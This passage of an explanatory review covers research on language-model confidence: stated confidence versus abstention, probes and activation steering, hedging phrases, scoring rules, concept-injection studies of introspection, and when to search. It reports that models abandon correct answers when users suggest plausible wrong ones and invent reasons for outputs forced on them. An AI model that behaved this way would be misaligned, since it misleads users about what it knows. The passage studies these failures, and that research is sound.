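| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

With the ten classes, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in all eight cases. The numerical scale gave a similar result except for the Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for over 98% of its answers. Token-probability confidence predicted the decision and correctness about equally well in six cases, but there was a clear gap for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

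Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well than token probability did. With the ten classes, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65, and token probability had one between 0.62 and 0.80. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53.

Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on four benchmarks, some of them much harder. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. The comparison with token probability is less useful for these models because, by the end of a long chain of reasoning, they often give nearly all the probability to one option. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could measure both, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did.

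The gap partly reflects how poorly the models decided when to abstain. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. As predictors of which answers were right, these decisions have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.169 − 0.141)/2, or about 0.51. A measure that predicted the decisions perfectly would therefore predict correctness barely better than chance. GPT-4o's decisions were better, with an AUROC of about 0.60 by the same calculation, but its token probabilities reached 0.74. Its decisions therefore used only some of the information about correctness in its output probabilities.

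The wording of the third prompt also affected abstention. The standard version included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The gaps for stated confidence remained, so they don't depend on the warning.

### The rival account: a threshold on a noisy estimate

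A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence measures anything besides the chance of being right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. It abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and predicts every decision to abstain or answer, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because many answers at 60% are right and some at 90% are wrong. The gap is 0.30, larger than any in the table.

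Kumaran recognised this problem and tried to separate two accounts. On the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of truth and the model commits when the estimate exceeds a threshold. On the second, stated confidence also contains a tendency to commit that has nothing to do with truth. He used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about truth and fitted a straight line:

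stated confidence = α + β × token-probability confidence + residual

The residual is the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. Kumaran argued that it should be noise and predict nothing if the first account is right, and that it should predict whether the model abstains, but not whether its answer is correct, if the second is right.

With the ten-class ratings, the residual of stated confidence after removing token probability predicted abstention in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. The residual of token probability after removing stated confidence predicted both, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

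Kumaran found that the rest of stated confidence predicts whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct. This rules out the idea that the rest is extra evidence about truth, but it doesn't rule out the first account as he describes it, in which the model applies its threshold to the noisy estimate itself. Noise that raises the estimate would then make the model more likely to commit without making its answer more likely to be correct. His test excludes only noise that arises when the model puts its confidence into words and doesn't affect the later decision.

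The model gave its rating and made its decision in separate prompts, so any noise they share must have a common source, which could be an error in judging the same answer. If the model overestimates how plausible a wrong answer is, it may rate the answer highly in one prompt and commit to it in the other, even if it has no separate signal of commitment.

The two accounts have much the same consequence for a user, because in both, stated confidence contains something that influences the model's behaviour but doesn't help to identify its errors. The result only partly supports the hypothesis. The model's stated confidence is connected to its behaviour, as the third and fourth steps require, but both are only loosely connected to whether the answer is right.

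### The later decision in Gemma's activations

Kumaran also examined activations in the two Gemma models, recorded immediately after the answer. This position corresponds to the line break in the earlier study, and here too it comes before the prompt about abstaining. At each layer, he trained one probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later abstain.

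| Model | Best AUROC, correctness | Best AUROC, later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.94 |

In Gemma 4, the correctness probe levelled off by layer 30, while the decision probe kept improving until layer 38. Together, the three confidence measures predicted Gemma 4's decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contain information about the decision that none of the measures captures. Most of this information appears after the answer. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the best probes reached 0.53 for correctness and 0.68 for the decision.

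The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in Gemma 4, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This is limited evidence of two separate signals, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The difference in AUROC is more informative, but it depends on how Gemma 4 makes its decisions, and those decisions were almost unrelated to correctness in this test.

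To find out whether the activations influence the decision, Kumaran took the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. He derived a second direction from token probability in the same way. The two overlapped, so he removed the overlap:

v′ = v − (v · t) t

Here v is the direction for stated confidence, and t, which is scaled to length 1, is the direction for token probability. Subtracting v's component along t leaves v′, which is perpendicular to t.

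When Kumaran pushed Gemma 4's activations towards low confidence along v′ during the third step, the model abstained more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. Pushing along the part of the token-probability direction perpendicular to v also changed how often it abstained. So more than one kind of confidence affects the decision to abstain, and at least one of them is specific to what the model states. This evidence comes only from Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, the original two directions were so similar (cosine about 0.80) that Kumaran did not try to separate their effects.

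### Accuracy that the stated number leaves out

A model may have a good estimate of its accuracy but fail to use it when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances of being right without answering.

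In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in its target, and the stated-confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in its own. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar take these results to mean that the model represents how likely it is to be wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this.

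Nearly perpendicular probes are again weak evidence, but Miao and Ungar also made a more convincing comparison. They computed one direction for confidence and one for accuracy, each time subtracting the average activations for low values from the average for high values. When the model only rated its chances, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations associated with high stated confidence resembled those associated with low accuracy. They call this the *reasoning contamination effect*. If the effect holds more generally, asking for an answer and a confidence rating together, as many users do, would be a poor way to get a useful rating.

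A model's stated confidence can easily change without any new evidence. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along its confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on MMLU from 48.5% to 88.3%, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 18.9%.

Their remedy uses two separate runs, the first to estimate the model's accuracy with the probe and the second to push the stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of four to seven. A developer can therefore put useful information into the stated number, but this probe, like others, must be trained on marked answers.

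The amount of recoverable information also depends on the questions. In Kumaran's test, even a trained probe reached only 0.66 for Gemma 4. Kumaran had made SimpleQA's questions multiple choice by adding wrong options, and in about 80% of its errors Gemma 4 chose the one closest in meaning to the right answer. Such errors are probably harder to detect than failures on the difficult mathematics problems that Miao and Ungar's test included.

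### When the conversation continues

These experiments end after one answer, but a user may question that answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared four measures over the course of short conversations: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's text, P(True), and a linear probe that he trained on first answers and left unchanged. He separated what the user does (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from any answer the user supplies. The probe's input is the activations averaged over the tokens of the current answer. If the probe measures truth, its score should rise when a wrong answer becomes right and not when the model repeats a mistake.

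For Qwen2.5-7B, the reading rose in both situations. Tran asked the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Afterward, 81 trivia answers remained wrong. They came from 80 questions, and the reading rose on 79 of them. It fell when the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, as a truth signal should. Tran concludes that the reading is associated with the answer the model keeps, but does not claim that it causes the model to keep that answer.

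The result held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions that the probe had not seen in training, and the results for Llama 3 8B gave some support after Tran cleaned up the model's answers. It did not hold on such questions for four other models, so it may be specific to a few models. Even so, it is a reason for caution about using a probe in a new setting, because a probe that separates right from wrong first answers may respond to something else later in the conversation.

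The other three measures didn't agree with the probe or with one another. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when the user supplied the correct answer and accuracy rose. The probability of the answer's text often increased at the same time. P(True) hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, but it dropped by about 0.85 on average when the user persuaded the model to give up a right answer for a wrong one. If all four measures reflected a single belief, they should have changed together.

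Repeated asking corrected two of the 81 persistent errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. When offered the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly, so abstention didn't separate errors from facts very well. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases. But it also abandoned many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one, so accepting a correction doesn't show that the model checked it.

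### Whether hedging words have a stable meaning

In most conversations, a model expresses doubt with phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" rather than percentages, and people may read these phrases differently from how the model uses them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore judged each model by its own usage. If a model consistently used "perhaps" to mean it was 90% sure, a reader who knew this could infer its confidence from the word.

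They estimated the model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further responses to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict it. The confidence attached to a phrase E is then the average over the S sentences in which it appears:

confidence(E) = (1/S) Σ confidence(sentence)

They calculated this for 13 models on 11 datasets, treating the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own.

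Within a dataset, the average confidence for a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. A small error can therefore be misleading, because the confidence behind a phrase is easy to predict if every phrase has nearly the same average. Two Gemini 3 models had the smallest errors within a dataset but also the least variation between phrases.

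The order of most models' phrases was fairly consistent across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn much less from which hedge these two models use than from whether they hedge.

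In the Qwen3 family, the error across datasets fell from 0.26 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.13 at 32 billion, but the 1.7B model kept its hedging phrases in a more consistent order than the 32B model did. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, changes internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive the wording is.

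Liu and Cohan's standard is output consistency, so even a perfect result would not help with confident errors.

### Training with a proper scoring rule

A developer can also train a model to state better numbers. Miao and Ungar mention earlier work that does this with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is an example. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is

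p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by stating a different number, and the first is zero only when c = p. It therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence or hedging everything.

This corrects calibration more readily than discrimination. In Kumaran's test on SimpleQA, Gemma 4 was right 58% of the time, and its ten-class ratings had a calibration error of 0.35. Saying "58%" after every answer would remove that error and give a Brier score of about 0.24, but, as with Model B earlier, the stated confidence would not help identify mistakes. To lower the Brier score further, Gemma 4 would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the best signals Kumaran found in the model did so with an AUROC of about 0.66.

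P(IK), from the 2022 experiments, gives an idea of what such training can achieve, although it is a separate output and not part of the text the model generates. Training on labels such as "I know" and "I don't know" normally uses another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one. The P(IK) probabilities were useful for familiar kinds of question but much less reliable on some unfamiliar tasks.

Neither Kumaran nor Miao and Ungar measured the decision–truth gap before and after training with a scoring rule, so their results can't show that such training closes the gap. A model could learn to state better numbers while its decisions still depended on the old internal state. Kumaran suggests training that state as well, since both the report and the decision seem to draw on it. But closing the gap would be the wrong goal in itself, because the honest model with a 70% threshold had a gap of 0.30,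 and a model whose confidence predicted neither its decisions nor its errors would have a gap of zero.

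## Whether self-reports draw on internal states

A model can correctly report that it is unsure just because a question looks hard, which someone who had never used the model could also see. The hypothesis requires *introspection*, meaning a self-report that the internal state causes and that nobody could infer from outside cues alone.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set out four criteria for it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

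1. *Accuracy.* The model describes its state correctly.
2. *Grounding.* If the state were different, the description would change. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating a sentence from its training.
3. *Internality.* The state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written. A model that reads its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it fails this criterion.
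4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the state as its own before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "love" simply because that word has become likely.

Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth.

### Labels that the input gives away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* how easily outside cues can affect a test of introspection. They re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who gave Llama 3.1 8B short statements about people's actions, some of them unethical. Ji-An and colleagues labelled each statement by where the model's activations fell along a chosen direction. Given enough labelled examples in its prompt, the model could predict the labels of new statements. This looked like introspection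 because the labels came from the model's own activations.

But the direction separated ethical from unethical acts, so the model could have been judging the ethics. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before deriving the direction. The new direction was still a definite property of the activations, but the model could no longer infer a statement's label from its meaning. Its accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions derived without ethical labels. For those, a probe given only the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, did at least as well as the model.

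The model's failure with shuffled labels means that its earlier success was poor evidence that it has access to its activations. The failure doesn't prove that it has no access, because an arbitrary direction may be harder to report than a meaningful one.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment more closely related to uncertainty. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model held a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt supplied evidence for Rome. They sorted the strengths into three levels and had the model predict the level. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a probe given only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting how common the names are. A model could therefore seem to report the strength of its belief when it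 was only responding to a familiar name.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

One way to control for outside cues is to give an outsider the same information and see whether the model still does better. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did this with models that were among the strongest of their day. Their questions concerned some property of a reply that the model had not yet written. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The question would then be what the second character of its reply would be, and the right answer would be "u". The main comparison had four steps:

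1. The team recorded how Llama 3.1 70B replied to a large number of prompts.
2. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own replies, without writing out the reply or any reasoning first.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama.
4. They tested both models on kinds of prompts that the training had not included.

They then exchanged the roles, so that each model also tried to predict GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

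| Predictor | Llama's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by 17 and 13 percentage points. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. A lack of training data doesn't explain GPT-4o's weaker predictions of Llama either, since their accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

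Training also improved the models' estimates of how their replies would vary. On one task, the average error of these estimates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after a model trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after it trained on another model's. Each training example contained only the most likely reply, so the examples carried no information about the alternatives.

Binder and colleagues then tested whether a model had merely memorised a description of itself. They took the GPT-4o that could already predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. This also changed how it replied to other prompts. Where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had shifted towards the new behaviour, though most were still wrong.

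Self-prediction failed on long responses. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply better than by always guessing the most common outcome. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a user's hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Training on self-prediction brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge.

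Binder and colleagues suggest that *self-simulation* could explain both the successes and the failures. The model would compute its reply ("Fuji") in earlier layers and extract the property ("u") in later ones. A whole film review would be too long to compute this way. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model access that outsiders lack, but they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense, because the model would only be doing its usual computation without outputting the result. Song and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself.

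A model could use self-simulation to estimate how much its answers would vary, but not whether they are true. The trained confidence that Yax and colleagues studied has the same limit. This limit may explain why the advantage was much smaller in the 2022 two-model test, where the models had to predict correctness.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment puts a known state into the network and asks the model about it. The text stays the same whether or not he does this, so an outsider who reads only the prompt has nothing to go on. The method, called *concept injection*, works as follows:

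1. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey records its activations just before it replies. He subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference, v, stands for the concept of bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. He then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials he adds v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.
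4. A trial counts as a success only if the model says that it detects a thought before it has mentioned the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

The order in step 4 is meant to ensure internality, because a model under injection tends to start talking about bread and could then infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's newest model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. This figure probably overstates the model's ability slightly, because it is the best result from many combinations. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect a thought.

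Injection might simply make a model more inclined to say yes. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B an injection raises the score of "yes" regardless of the question, with a correlation of 0.999 between the detection question and a factual question whose answer is no. A yes-or-no test of a small model may therefore measure only this bias toward yes.

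Random vectors triggered detection less often. They had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8, compared with strength 2 for the main result, and even then only 9 of 100 trials succeeded. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of the same size can do different amounts of damage to the computation. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. The words the models claimed to detect in those trials, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

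### Which layers and which models

Opus 4.1 detected concepts most often when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through the network. He took each concept's vector from the same layer where he injected it, so this peak in detection reflects where the model represents concepts as well as where it can detect them.

In another test, Lindsey forced the model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. When he injected "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for it. The injection worked best slightly past the halfway point of the model's layers and failed at the layer that was best for detection. He concludes that the model uses several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability.

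In open models the best layer was much shallower. In the replication described below, detection rates for Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B were highest between a quarter and a third of the way through the layers. An earlier version of *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives layer 2 of 80, the shallowest layer tested, as the best for Llama 3.1 70B. These results don't support the idea that models become able to report their states at a fixed depth.

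The evidence on model scale is also mixed. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable Claude models in the test and did best, which led Lindsey to suggest that introspection may emerge as models improve. But among the other Claude models, performance did not follow capability closely. The base models he tried made many false alarms, and none scored above zero once he subtracted these, so post-training seems essential. Versions of the same models with different post-training also gave quite different results. Lindsey warns that too many things differ between Claude models to say which differences matter, and Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes.

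### Detecting a thought without identifying it

In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald at the University of Texas replicated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They ran about 88,000 injection trials on the two large open models, using 821 concepts. They calculated their rates from coherent replies only, because strong injections often produce gibberish.

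| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of naming the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

So the basic effect isn't unique to Claude, although there were so few control trials that the true false-alarm rate could be several percent. The larger model also did worse, but the two models come from different families, so this may be weak evidence about the effect of size.

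Both models were much better at reporting that a concept had been injected than at naming it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. "Apple" was the most common for both, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to what was injected, their wrong guesses should at least have resembled the right concept.

Further experiments separated detection from identification:

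- The researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, where it could read it. At the layer with the biggest improvement, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%. Detection never improved by more than about 11 points.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
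- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and then works out its content, mostly because the injection keeps pushing it towards the concept. They compare this with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

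Even detection was less clear than the zero false alarms suggest. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injection as often as it said so about itself. At one of the better layers and a high injection strength, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still said yes more often to questions about its own state than to these control questions, so some effect remains after the controls. But a good part of the raw detection rate comes from a tendency to agree with questions of this kind.

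The models' internal states also contained signs of detection that their answers left out. In trials where the models answered that they had detected nothing, the logit lens often showed a ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers that was 10 to 1,000 times its normal value. The last layers then lowered the ratio.

### An injection or anything unusual

Singh and colleagues ask what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which one the models detect. Singh and colleagues add a third kind of trial, called *gaslight*, in which they leave the activations alone but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept.

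When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could choose only between an injection and nothing, they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also classified gaslight trials as injections. Given "prompt manipulation" as a third option, with an explanation of it, Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result with two options and failed with three. By Lindsey's measure, Llama would have had much stronger introspection than Claude.

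Beyond their experiment, Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a model introspects. They require *second-order computation*, in which a model represents its own states as states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain length would detect many injections without doing this. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, and no outsider could match them from the text. Since a successful report can come from either kind of mechanism, they conclude that even a model that passed their three-way test would not have shown introspection in this sense. They ask for evidence from inside the network that it has a monitoring process that researchers can disrupt separately from the process it monitors.

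Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection on Lindsey's criteria, rather than an alternative to it, as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the injected state into words. They also designed a harder task, in which they inject a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt or at none. The model must name the position or answer "none", and only its first token counts. A general inclination to say yes would not help the model choose among the ten positions, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

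| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions. They overstate what the models can do with an arbitrary concept, because the team kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama's answers also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

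Zou and colleagues then looked for the mechanism among the models' *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, and found two groups. A set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of all heads, affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. In one test, the team set the gate heads to their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The model reported the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location.

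This answers part of the criticism, because the models can locate an injection and their reports depend on identifiable parts of the network. When the concept's word replaced the candidate token in the text and nothing was injected, the models did not reliably pick out that position, so an odd word is not enough to produce the result. But a simple alarm connected to a pointer would also have two separable parts, and Zou and colleagues did not run the gaslight test. Their evidence does not settle whether the process is second-order, although it shows how the models produce a report.

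### From injected concepts to a model's own doubt

The dispute over second-order computation matters less to the hypothesis than it may seem. For a model to decline to answer because its uncertainty signal is high, its report only has to follow that signal. The model doesn't need to represent the signal as a state of its own, or detect whether the signal came from the prompt or from a researcher. Injection experiments show that models can produce some reports that follow an internal state, which rules out the strongest sceptical view, that everything a model says about itself is imitation.

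It is much less clear how far the result extends to uncertainty. An injection is a large, artificial disturbance of a kind no model met in training, which Lindsey lists as a limitation of his work. Doubt is present to some degree in every answer, and a useful report must indicate how much. A mechanism that detects only that something is unusual can't distinguish 60% confidence from 90%. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to injections and think other mechanisms may dominate elsewhere.

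*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable from the activations where the answer forms. Researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. But only one way of asking produced more reports of the state than its matched controls did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore fail to report a state when asked, even when the state influences its behaviour and the model can be trained to name it.

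In the closest experiments on uncertainty itself, Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's stated confidence by swapping activations. These experiments satisfy grounding and internality but not the fourth criterion, because pushing a model along a direction for high confidence and getting a high number is much like pushing it towards "love" and getting the word "love".

Lindsey also warns against treating a model's knowledge of its limits as introspection. A model can say whether it knows something by using a circuit that recognises names, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, without examining how it retrieves the facts.

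If the models have an anomaly detector, it would also be bad at catching confident errors. In the false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied, the activations looked almost the same as those behind correct answers, so the detector would register nothing unusual.

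## Answering, abstaining or looking it up

The fourth step of the hypothesis requires only that a model decline to answer or look for evidence when its uncertainty signal is high. It can do either without describing its uncertainty. When it should do so depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much a search would help.

### What a search is worth

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

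p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so answering beats abstaining when p is above 50%. Now suppose the model can search first, at a cost of 0.1, and that a search leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Searching is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Answering from memory is worth more only if 2p − 1 is above 0.7, so the model should search whenever its confidence is below 85%. For a search that costs c and leads to a right answer with probability q, the model should prefer searching to answering from memory when

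p < q − c/2

The rule requires estimates of how likely the model is to answer correctly without searching and how likely a search is to lead to a right answer. If a search led to a right answer only half the time, it would be worth −0.1 on average, and an unsure model would do better to abstain.

Better discrimination also raises the average score under this rule. Model A from the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, with 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. It should answer the 60 from memory and search on the other 40, for an average score of 0.76. Model B, with 78% confidence in every answer, should search every time and would score 0.70. A model with the same knowledge and perfect discrimination would search only on the 22 questions it would otherwise get wrong, and would score 0.93.

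The rule fails on confident errors, which occur because the answer and the confidence signal come from the same learned associations. Suppose a model is 95% confident on some group of questions but right on only 30% of them. It skips the search because the estimated score is 0.9 for answering and 0.7 for searching. Answering actually averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is 1.1 less than searching would have earned. Skipping the search was the right choice given the estimate, so a better decision rule would not have helped.

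### Estimating before answering

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The simplest systems do this for every question. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and searches only if the draft contains low-probability tokens. Self-RAG, by Asai and colleagues, trains a model to produce special tokens that trigger a search and grade the passages it returns. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compares 35 methods for deciding when to retrieve, 27 of which are established uncertainty estimates.

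Estimates that need a draft answer, or several, can take longer than the search they are meant to save. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate whether a question is within a model's knowledge before the model writes anything. Their method, Internal Confidence, has three steps:

1. A prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, "Yes" or "No".
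2. At every layer, and at each of the last few tokens of the prompt, they compute the probability of "Yes" as if that layer were the last one.
3. They average these probabilities, giving most weight to the last layer and the last token. The weight is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from that point.

With these weights, the second-to-last layer counts 37% as much as the last, and the layer before it only 2%. The estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the end of the network. It needs no marked answers and only one pass through the question.

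The table compares it with the most accurate of eight methods that score a written answer, using Qwen2.5 14B. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Questions | AUROC, Internal Confidence | Seconds per question | AUROC, best answer-based method | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.2 | 0.781 | 12.4 |
| SciQ | 0.626 | 0.2 | 0.715 | 12.9 |
| GSM8k | 0.668 | 0.3 | 0.685 | 25.1 |

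On GSM8k the answer-based methods took between 9.8 and 180.6 seconds, so Internal Confidence was roughly 30 to 600 times faster. Chen and colleagues also call its accuracy there the best, but in their own results the probability of the whole answer scores slightly higher.

The team tested Internal Confidence as a trigger for web search. Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered trivia questions from memory when Internal Confidence was above a threshold and received search results when it was below. The team reports that at some thresholds the model could skip some searches without losing accuracy.

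Finding such a threshold takes some trial and error because Internal Confidence scores are not reliable as probabilities. With Qwen on TriviaQA, their calibration error was 26.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a plain average over layers and tokens, which discriminated slightly less well. A developer who searched whenever Internal Confidence fell below 85% would therefore not be applying the rule above.

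The method also did badly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For all three models in the study, the probability of "Yes" at the last layer and token had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.43, which is below chance. The models tended to give a higher probability of being able to answer the questions they got wrong, so a system using this signal would have tended to look up answers the model already had right. The team raised the scores to between 0.56 and 0.63 by using 100 marked questions to find a better place in each network to centre the average, but this gave up the method's main advantage of not needing an answer key.

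Its results on model scale are mixed. On the three original datasets, average AUROC rose from 0.598 for the 3.8B model to 0.642 for an 8B model and 0.671 for the 14B model. On three harder datasets, including TruthfulQA, the averages were 0.610, 0.610 and 0.572, in the same order. The models come from different families, so neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of size.

### Choosing when to search

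In many current systems no outside threshold decides when to search. The model has a search tool and calls it, or doesn't. Such a system is an *agent* when the model can take several steps of this kind towards a goal. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how well seven models make this choice. They ran every question in three ways:

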